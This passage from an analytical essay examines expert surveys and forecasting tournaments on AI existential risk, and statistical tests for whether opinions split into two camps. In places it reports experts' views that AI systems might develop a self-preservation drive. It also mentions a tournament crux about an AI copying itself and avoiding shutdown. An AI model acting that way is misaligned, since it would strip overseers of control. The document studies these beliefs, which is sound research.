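The 2011 form used a broader term, "existential catastrophe", which gave people at the Oxford conference more reason to put a high probability on the worst outcome. They were also more likely than a typical machine learning researcher to know the term. Labels could therefore explain part of the high peak at the bad end in 2011, but they can't explain why AGI conference attendees and the most-cited researchers gave such different answers in 2012 and 2013, because both groups filled in the same form.

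Nobody appears to have tested how the wording of the outcome labels affects the forecasts. Grace and colleagues gave all their respondents the same five labels. Their closest test was on a different question, about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Everyone saw four examples of such research, and a random half also saw a fifth, about bias in AI. The fifth example made no detectable difference to the answers. But a fifth example can influence people much less than the only example in a category, especially when that example is human extinction.

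The 2023 data may already allow a test of a related effect. According to AI Impacts, about half the respondents were randomly assigned to rate everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction. Comparing their answers to the outcome question with everyone else's would show whether thinking about ordinary harms first leads people to put more weight on "on balance bad".

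A future round could easily test the effect of the examples directly by showing half the respondents the present labels and the other half the five categories without examples. With 2,704 people, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be under four percentage points for a share like the 38% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The researchers could also count how many people in each half rated both extremes above the middle. If that number fell sharply without the examples, the wording of the labels would be responsible for some of the two-peaked answers.

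## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Survey respondents usually spend a few minutes on questions about the long-run effects of AI and never hear from anyone who disagrees with them. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute has run studies in which people work on these questions for weeks, explain their answers and try to change one another's minds. These studies are good at showing how far people disagree and whether arguing reduces the disagreement, but not at showing whether one person thinks very good and very bad outcomes are both likely.

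### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were about half superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. (Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but counts 88 superforecasters' answers about AI, so the two totals have probably changed places.)

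Participants worked in teams over four stages to revise their forecasts and the written reasons for them. Each team also summarised the main arguments its members had made. Prizes for good explanations gave participants a reason to persuade others as well as to forecast accurately.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The XPT could not wait until 2100 to pay its forecasters, so it used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. Each person gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. People scored higher the closer their predictions were to what those groups actually said.

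Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 20%, and predicts that the typical superforecaster will say 1% and the typical expert 5%. The score compares the 1% and the 5% with the two groups' actual forecasts. The 20% isn't scored, so people can give an unusual forecast without losing money, but they also earn nothing if it proves right.

These were the median probabilities of two kinds of disaster caused by AI:

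| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

"Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is a very high bar. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades. "Extinction" included any event that left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

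The AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement about AI probably comes from different views of how fragile the world is in general.

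The organisers advertised for participants, so the experts weren't a random sample of their fields. The call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked interested people to answer questions about their views on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, in which many people work on AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Only about 30 AI experts answered the questions in the table, so the 3% is the median of a small and unusual group.

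### Does assuming AGI raise the estimates?

Unlike the outcome question, the XPT forecasts don't assume that AGI will exist, but a survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that it arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who took part in the survey gave a median of 1% for extinction from AI by 2100, up from 0.225% in the tournament. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate if they assume AGI.

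The later question's broader wording, rather than its assumption of AGI, could explain most of the rise. As Hadshar quotes it, the question asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause. In the tournament itself, the medians for extinction from any cause by 2100 were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts from all fields, with no assumption about AGI.

The same survey asked about extinction by 2200, again assuming AGI by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 3% and the AI experts' was 7%. The experts' median was a little over twice the superforecasters', instead of six times, which suggests that some of the disagreement is about when a disaster would happen.

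### Why discussion changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of debate. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

If two people pool their evidence and reason perfectly from it, their forecasts should move closer together. Karger and colleagues think the participants may instead have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on long-range questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The researchers' main evidence is that strong believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. These believers also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

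Some participants gave more ordinary reasons in comments on the institute's announcement. One had never known a written comment thread to change people's minds the way a conversation can. Another said that teammates were mostly anonymous usernames and that feedback often took more than a week, by which time the participant had forgotten the question. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another commenter cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The XPT is good evidence that this way of arguing didn't work, but a better way might still change people's minds.

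The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the risk from AI differed eightfold.

### Which side forecast better?

The less worried participants seem to have had better reciprocal scores. Among the fifth of AI experts who best predicted other people's forecasts, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, though this top fifth was only five people.

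The pattern also has a simpler possible explanation. Most participants gave low estimates, so if people tend to assume that others think as they do, those with very high estimates will predict everyone else's badly. People with low estimates would then score higher whether or not their estimates were correct. The superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, and many of them may already have known each other. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say.

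Real outcomes are a better test, and some are now available. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. On AI, both groups had expected too little progress:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
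|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' better record on AI is only weak evidence that they are right about its dangers, because these four results aren't independent. All four reflect one big surprise, the faster progress in language models. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

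The institute also compared each person's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Short-term accuracy was no more informative in the AI Digest survey. More XPT questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

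### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and closer contact. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out what they disagree about and what evidence would change their minds.

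The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had eleven domain experts recommended by people in the effective altruism community, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts and debating online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

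The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. These changes closed about a fifth of the gap in percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned group became less worried. Their median was still about 170 times the sceptics'. Many participants said that the project's arguments weren't why they had changed their forecasts.

The gap between the two groups remained after 80 hours of work, and ignorance of the other side's case is a poor explanation for it. The institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, although one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's list, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The groups also agreed that powerful AI is possible. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform human thinking in more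 than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

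The institute found that different starting points lay behind these disagreements. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group began with the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. This group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did, who wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

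A reader suggested that this last difference may come from the positions themselves, because sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if such an argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't strong enough.

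The groups also searched for cruxes, events by 2030 that would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about 5% on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the typical pair of opponents.

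The sceptics' and concerned participants' forecasts were much closer over a longer period and for a wider range of harms. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether the danger falls in this century, which cannot be seen from a single figure for 2100. The project's peer-reviewed report is Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

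The 22 starting forecasts can't show whether experts in general fall into two camps, because the organisers selected participants to form two camps. Suppose the estimates of 1,000 experts form a single hump around 3%, with fewer people further out. If an organiser invites eleven people who say less than 0.5% and eleven who say more than 15%, a chart of their answers will have two peaks and nothing in the middle. Choosing participants this way is sensible for studying a disagreement, but it can't show how common either view is.

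The XPT has a milder form of the same problem. Its organisers didn't select people for their opinions, but the two groups they recruited, superforecasters and experts, turned out to disagree. If a chart of all the answers had two peaks, their heights would depend partly on how many people the organisers recruited from each group.

### Field's two clusters

A survey that doesn't choose its respondents by opinion has a better chance of finding out whether there are camps. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that AI experts cluster into two viewpoints, one that sees AI as a "controllable tool" and one that sees it as an "uncontrollable agent". ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

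Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, or about 10%. Most of the people he emailed had published papers at NeurIPS. He also included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where he did the project. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field linked two statements when the correlation between their ratings was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we could always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

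These clusters of statements don't establish that there are two clusters of people. Correlations like these also appear when people are spread evenly from unworried to very worried. Height and weight, for example, are correlated even though people don't fall into two distinct size groups. A correlation of 0.25 is also weak: one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

The published percentages suggest a lot of overlap between "tool" and "agent" beliefs. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, a "tool" belief, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, an "agent" belief. These figures add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. Someone can consistently think that a danger is exaggerated and still want experts to work on it.

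The safety researchers agreed much less that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. But this group probably had only seven people, because all nine of its published averages are multiples of 1/7 (11/7 rounds to 1.57, for example). Most of them came from one fellowship, so they are unlikely to represent everyone in AI safety.

Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety research were less worried. Of his respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The more familiar people were with it, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this research. As with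 prior thought in the ESPAI, worry could also lead people to learn more about the subject. When he had respondents read short texts about AI, their views barely changed, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had read a great deal without becoming much more worried.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) later repeated the claim in a stronger form, citing Field for "two polarized camps" of experts, one with a low P(doom) and the other with a high P(doom). But the clusters were based on experts' agreement with nine statements, not on probability estimates, so they can't show that experts' estimates of P(doom) fall into low and high groups.

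### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to question the same people regularly for three years. At launch the experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The economists and policy specialists add some of the knowledge that a group made up only of machine learning authors would lack.

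In the first three rounds, experts from different professions mostly agreed with one another. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found statistically significant differences in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. Superforecasters also mostly agreed with the experts, though they expected somewhat less progress where the two groups differed.

Experts within each profession disagreed with one another. The median expert expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 25% of US sales of newly approved drugs by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 50% or more, and another quarter said 10% or less.

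The panel's median expert expected AI's impact by 2040 to be on the scale of electricity or the car. On average, experts gave a 32% chance that it would be at least as great as that of the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. These answers are only about the size of AI's effects, so an expert who expects an enormous impact could expect mostly benefits or mostly harm.

The ninth round, in May and June 2026, was about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe on the XPT's scale, with more than 10% of humanity dead within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert's answers were:

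| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, this is less than the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave for 2100 with no assumption about progress. Experts may have become less worried since 2022, but the difference could easily be due to which experts were asked. The XPT's figure came from 30 AI specialists in a tournament that recruited heavily from the effective altruism community, while LEAP's experts include economists and many others who don't specialise in AI risk.

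In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that, if AI ever causes a smaller disaster (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage), the first will come by 2035.

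The experts also forecast more severe lesser harms if progress was rapid. The median expert expected Americans to report $70 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2031 if progress was rapid and $46 billion if it was slow. With rapid progress, experts saw about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

The institute planned to focus the next round on the benefits of AI. Because LEAP surveys the same people each round, the institute could match each person's forecasts of benefits with their forecasts of harm. If those who expect the greatest benefits also see the greatest danger, that would support what Sandberg and Bostrom reported in 2011. The matched forecasts still wouldn't provide each person's full profile.

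### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's first report also contained a mistake that affects how people can use its numbers. The panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at that time, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% slow progress, but the institute announced these percentages as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

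*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. One panelist might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" progress and the rest will choose something slower. Another might think there is a 23% chance that AI will change so much that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. If both give the share they expect on average, both answer 23%, even though only the second thinks that most of the panel might choose "rapid".

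The second panelist might not even answer 23%. The critic gave the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree by then, so a sensible answer is close to 0% or close to 100%, and neither is the probability of an eruption.

The post also criticised the scenarios because even the slow one included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. People who expected AI to stall had no scenario to choose, and the critic thought such a high starting point might push everyone's answers upwards.

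One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower progress than the slow scenario describes, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that level. The author defended asking people to predict the panel's verdict, because this makes it possible to reward accurate answers to a question with no official result, but agreed that the report should have mentioned the "best matching" condition.

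After a second critic, who writes as titotal, took up the argument, the institute went further and had rewritten the result by 2 December 2025. The report now says the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

The correction affects any estimate of overall risk based on the 2026 forecasts. To get the probability of a catastrophe, one multiplies the chance of each of the three scenarios by the chance of a catastrophe in it, then adds the results. The 10% risk of catastrophe by 2100 under rapid progress shouldn't be multiplied by 23%, because the 23% is a forecast of how a panel will vote, not the chance of rapid progress. The panel's answers don't show how likely its members thought rapid progress was.

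## Testing whether the answers have two peaks

The way a poll groups its answers can create two peaks out of one, so a chart with high bars at both ends doesn't prove that experts have split into two camps. The forum post *Various AI doom pathways and how likely they are* inferred such a split from a poll about the chance of AI causing extinction. It argued that small disagreements would produce a normal distribution (a bell curve), so a strongly bimodal result suggests that people estimate the risk by fundamentally different methods. A commenter replied that the poll was no evidence of bimodality at all, because the grouping of its answers could have produced the two peaks.

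### How one peak can look like two

The commenter measured probabilities in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2 and 1% has −4.6. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so it can show the difference between chances of one in a thousand and one in a million, which would be invisible on a percentage scale.

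Suppose people's estimates form a single bell curve in log-odds, with a mean of −2.5 (about 8%) and a standard deviation of 5. The limit of 1% then lies (−4.6 + 2.5)/5 = −0.42 standard deviations from the mean, and 34% of a bell curve lies below that point. The same steps give the other shares, and the last column repeats them for a standard deviation of 2:

| Estimate | Log-odds | Share, standard deviation 5 | Share, standard deviation 2 |
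|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | below −4.6 | 34% | 15% |
| 1 to 10% | −4.6 to −2.2 | 19% | 41% |
| 10 to 50% | −2.2 to 0 | 17% | 33% |
| Above 50% | above 0 | 31% | 11% |

When the standard deviation is 5, the bars at the two ends are the highest, even though the curve has one peak and there are no camps. This happens because the two middle ranges are each less than half a standard deviation wide, while the outer ranges have no limit, so most of the curve falls outside the two middle ranges.

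A standard deviation of 5 means a lot of disagreement, with about two thirds of the group answering between 0.06% and 92%. The commenter thought this amounted to only a few bits of evidence, where one bit doubles the odds. Seven bits multiply the odds by 128, which adds 4.9 to the log-odds, so people who weigh the same few arguments differently could end up that far apart. This also weakens the post's original argument, because evidence multiplies odds, so small disagreements about it add up in log-odds, where one might expect a bell curve.

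The commenter's curve doesn't show that the people in the poll were undivided, since two separate clusters could produce the same four shares. Published researchers also seem to disagree less than this. The quartiles of the 2024 ESPAI answers about extinction or disempowerment were 1% and 25%. A bell curve with those quartiles has a standard deviation of about 2.6 and puts 25%, 35%, 26% and 14% in the four ranges, which is a single peak. (It's only a rough fit, because its median is 5.5% and the real one was 10%.)

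### The number of peaks depends on the scale

The U shape doesn't come only from using four coarse ranges. If the log-odds of a probability follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability itself has a logit-normal distribution. Its density, the height of the curve at p, is

f(p) = 1/(σ√(2π)) × 1/(p(1 − p)) × exp(−(ln(p/(1 − p)) − μ)²/(2σ²))

The factor 1/(p(1 − p)) corrects for the change of scale. It is 4 at a probability of 50% and about 101 at 1%. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 50% to 73%, but raising them from −5 to −4 moves it only from 0.7% to 1.8%. Answers that are widely spread in log-odds therefore bunch together near 0% and 100% on a percentage chart. When the mean is at 50%, the curve has two peaks if σ is greater than √2, or about 1.4. When the mean is further from 50%, σ must be larger to produce two peaks. In the commenter's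 example, the peaks are practically at 0% and 100%.

Ecologists run into the same problem when they estimate how likely a species is to live at a site. *A comment on priors for Bayesian occupancy models* (Northrup and Gerber, 2018) shows that a very wide bell curve in log-odds, which researchers often choose because it looks neutral, has two pronounced peaks when converted to probabilities. The paper also notes that the standard logistic distribution, which has one peak in log-odds, becomes completely flat between 0% and 100%.

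Log-odds are better for comparing how people weigh evidence, and percentages for calculating expected losses, so neither scale gives the true number of peaks. But if nobody answers between 10% and 60%, that range is empty on both scales. A claim that there are two camps is therefore safest when the gap between them is visible on both.

The 2023 ESPAI shows how much the choice of ranges matters. In that survey, 42% of answers gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability below 5%, 20% gave it between 5% and 10%, and 38% gave it 10% or more. A chart with one bar for each range would dip in the middle because the top range is 90 percentage points wide and the other two are 5 each. When each share is divided by the width of its range, the results fall steadily, from 8.4% of answers per percentage point to 4% and then 0.4%.

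One person's profile can get two peaks in a similar way, since the outcome question also has open-ended categories. "Extremely good" and "extremely bad" have no outer limit, while the three categories between them are bounded on both sides. Suppose someone thinks of the value of the future as a single number, with each middle category one unit wide, and their belief is a bell curve centred on "neutral". If its standard deviation is 1, their profile is 7/24/38/24/7. If it is 3, the profile is 31/13/13/13/31, because most of the wider curve lies outside the middle three categories. Someone with the wider curve is very unsure, but has no special reason to expect triumph or disaster. So even two clear peaks in one person's profile don't establish that the person thinks middling outcomes are unstable or unlikely for some particular reason.

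### Round numbers

Answers cluster at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50%, and each of these common answers makes a small peak. People rarely give numbers like 7% or 23%. If 100 people have estimates spread smoothly from 1% to 20% and each reports the nearest of 1, 5, 10 and 20%, a chart with one bar per percentage point shows four spikes with nothing between them.

The ESPAI answers are clearly rounded. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile of researchers' probabilities that machines will be able to do all tasks or all jobs within various periods. Of these 18 numbers, 16 are multiples of five. If people used every whole percentage equally often, about one in five would be a multiple of five.

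A spike at 50% can be especially misleading, because it is far from most estimates of catastrophe and looks like the centre of a second camp. Some people who answer 50% may believe the odds are even, but others may choose it because they have no idea.

Wider histogram bars or smoothing can remove false peaks. Sandberg and Bostrom smoothed the dates in their 2011 poll with a 10-year bell curve because respondents had typically rounded to the decade. But too much smoothing also merges real peaks, so the number of peaks depends partly on how much the analyst smooths.

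### Three statistical tools

The dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan introduced in 1985, avoids smoothing. It uses the cumulative curve F(x), the share of answers at or below x. If a distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the distance between the observed curve and the closest curve of that shape:

dip = the smallest value, over all single-peaked curves G, of the largest gap |F(x) − G(x)|

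*Z-Dip* (Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti, 2025) explains how to judge whether a dip is large. The analyst draws many random samples, each the same size as the real one, from a flat distribution, which is the single-peaked shape hardest to tell apart from a two-peaked one, and calculates the dip of each. If the observed dip is larger than 95% of the simulated dips, the analyst rejects the hypothesis of a single peak.

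The test needs every person's answer, and its result depends heavily on sample size. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* gives a limit of 0.037 for the dip in a sample of 200. The limit shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it is roughly 0.09 for the 35 forms of 2011 and 0.01 for the 2,704 answers of 2023. The test can easily miss two real peaks in a small poll. Di Martino and colleagues warn that in very large samples it picks up irregularities too small to matter. They suggest subtracting the average dip of flat samples from the observed dip, then dividing by the standard deviation of the flat samples' dips. On more than 88,000 distributions of opinions, this version agreed almost perfectly with the original. It makes polls of different sizes easier to compare, but where two peaks are real, the score still grows with the square root of the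 sample size.

Rounding is a more serious problem for surveys about AI. A smooth distribution with one peak can have a spike only at the peak. If a share s of the answers forms a spike anywhere else, the dip is at least s/2, because F jumps by s there and G can't. With 2,704 answers and a limit of 0.01, the answers fail the test if a little over 2% of people write exactly 5% and as many write exactly 10%. The raw ESPAI answers would therefore almost certainly fail, whether or not there are camps. An analyst could get around this by comparing the observed dip with the dips of single-peaked samples rounded in the same way.

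The bimodality coefficient needs only two summary numbers. One is skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, and the other is kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are:

coefficient = (skewness² + 1)/kurtosis

A flat distribution has a bimodality coefficient of 5/9, or about 0.56, and analysts take higher values as a sign of two peaks. In *Good things peak in pairs*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) give a version corrected for small samples and show that the coefficient can mislead. Among the sets of 100 values they made up, one with a single, lopsided peak scored above 5/9 and higher than a similar set with two clear peaks. The coefficient also has no proper significance test. They recommend using it with the dip test and looking at the chart when the two disagree.

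The coefficient fails on data with a long tail to the right, such as estimates of catastrophe. If nine people answer 5% and one answers 95%, the coefficient without the correction is 1, its highest possible value, which is the same as if five people gave each answer.

Mixture models look for groups more directly. An analyst fits one bell curve to the answers, then a combination of two, and checks whether the second fits enough better to justify the extra complexity. Two curves need five numbers (two means, two standard deviations and the share of people in one group), so this takes a fairly large sample. As *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015) points out, such a model will generally split a single group with a lopsided distribution into two. Fitting the model to log-odds would remove some of the lopsidedness, but answers of exactly 0% have no log-odds,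 so the analyst would have to replace them with some small number.

Two groups also don't always produce two peaks. If the groups are the same size and their answers form bell curves with the same standard deviation, the combined answers have two peaks only when the group means are more than twice that standard deviation apart. So a survey with only one peak may still contain separate groups of optimists and pessimists, which a mixture model could detect.

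These tools often disagree on real data. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* applied several of them to 22,283 genes measured in one study. The dip test rejected a single peak for 8 genes, while an index based on two bell curves exceeded its recommended cutoff for 1,596. In *A Unified Comparison of Stimulus-Driven, Endogenous Mandatory and ‘Free Choice’ Saccades*, a study of the timing of eye movements, mixture models favoured two peaks in 117 of 180 cases and the bimodality coefficient did so in 45. A report that expert opinion "tested as bimodal" would therefore be hard to interpret unless it named the test.

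### Counting two-peaked profiles

None of these tools examines a person's whole profile, because they all work on one number per person. For within-person bimodality, the simplest method is to count the people who rate both extremes above every middle category:

smaller of (extremely good, extremely bad) > largest of (on balance good, neutral, on balance bad)

A profile of 40/5/10/5/40 passes and 10/50/25/10/5 fails. The rule is strict enough that 60/20/5/5/10 fails despite a small second peak at the bad end, because 10 is less than 20. But 22/19/18/19/22 passes although it is nearly flat, so it would make sense to count again with a margin of, say, 10 points. For comparison, if people put five different numbers in the boxes at random, the two largest would be at the extremes one time in ten.

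The published results from 2023 already limit how many respondents can have two-peaked profiles. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 62% of respondents gave "extremely bad" less than 10%. They can have two peaks only if they also gave each middle category less than 10%, which leaves more than 60% for "extremely good". So the share of two-peaked profiles can't exceed 38% plus the share of respondents who gave "extremely good" more than 60%. That second group was probably small, because at least half of all respondents gave "extremely good" 10% or less. The 64% who gave some probability to both extremes must therefore include many people without two peaks, and two-peaked profiles were probably in the minority.

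A negative correlation between the probabilities of the two extremes, as in group B, does not by itself show that there are two camps. The five probabilities must add to 100%, so raising one means lowering others. This also means that the covariances of one probability with the other four add up to minus its own variance. If all five vary in the same way, the correlation between any two is −1/4. We should therefore expect a correlation of −0.25 between the extremes even without camps, while a positive correlation would be strong evidence that high hopes and great fears go together.

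It helps to look at how people divide the probability left after the worst outcome. Someone who gives 5% to "extremely bad" and 19% to "extremely good" puts a fifth of the remaining 95% on the best outcome. Someone who gives 50% and 10% also puts a fifth of the remainder there. The second person gives the best outcome a lower figure only because they have less probability left to distribute.

### How averages and medians make and hide peaks

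Even without a split like group B's, an average profile can have two peaks when nobody thinks an extreme outcome is the most likely:

| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Mean | 23 | 20 | 13 | 20 | 23 |
| Median | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

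Each of these three people thinks a middle category is the most likely, but each picks a different one. Their support for the middle is therefore spread over three categories, while two of them give some probability to each extreme. As a result, the mean is highest at both ends, and the medians make it look as if nobody expects anything in between.

Combining answers can also hide real peaks. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* describes a survey in which 75 of 135 researchers divided their probability among five ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, plus "other". The combined answers made all the scenarios look about equally likely, although individual researchers had definite opinions about which were more probable.

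The method of averaging matters even for a single probability. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts: 1% with 10%, and 0.1% with 10%. Their ordinary means are nearly equal, at 5.5% and 5.05%, but averaging the log-odds gives 3.2% and 1.0%. The ordinary mean barely changes when the lower forecast drops from 1% to 0.1%, so it hides much of the disagreement among low forecasts.

### The 2011 chart and the open data

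The 2011 chart, like the averages of groups A and B, could look the same whether individuals were uncertain or the group was split into two camps. But Sandberg and Bostrom's correlations offer some independent support for their claim that the group hadn't polarised. They compared 17 variables, the same as the number of answers on the form, including the five outcomes, so they almost certainly tested the correlation between the two extremes. In a group split as sharply as group B, that correlation would be −1, and anything stronger than about −0.55 would have counted as significant. None of the three significant correlations they report is between the two extremes. A sharp split is therefore unlikely, although a milder one could have gone unnoticed. The lack of a significant correlation doesn't show that individuals had two-peaked profiles, because it could also occur in a group whose members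 all favoured the middle.

Nobody appears to have published a dip test or a count of two-peaked profiles for the ESPAI outcome question, although the data are open. Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey covers dates instead of outcomes. He fitted a curve to each person's answers about when machines will be able to do every job, then read off the probability for particular years. For 2040 and 2060, most of the probabilities were near 0%, with a tail of higher ones. For 2080 and 2100, they formed one big cluster near 0% and another near 100%, and he calls opinion "extremely polarised". The answers about HLMI, which concern tasks instead of jobs, were never strongly bimodal.

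Those two clusters can arise without two schools of thought. Suppose people's expected dates form a single peak around 2090, and each person is sure of their own date to within a few years. If asked for the probability by 2090, nearly half would say almost 0% and nearly half almost 100%, because 2090 falls in the middle of the expected dates.

The survey's two answer formats may also have contributed. Respondents were randomly assigned to give either probabilities or dates, and the two formats produced quite different forecasts. The median respondent who gave probabilities saw a 10% chance of full automation within 50 years, while the median respondent who gave dates expected a 50% chance within 70 years. Curve fitting can also push answers towards the extremes. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the method used in earlier analyses produced a curve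 that reached 99.98% by then.

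## Reasons to expect very good or very bad outcomes and little between

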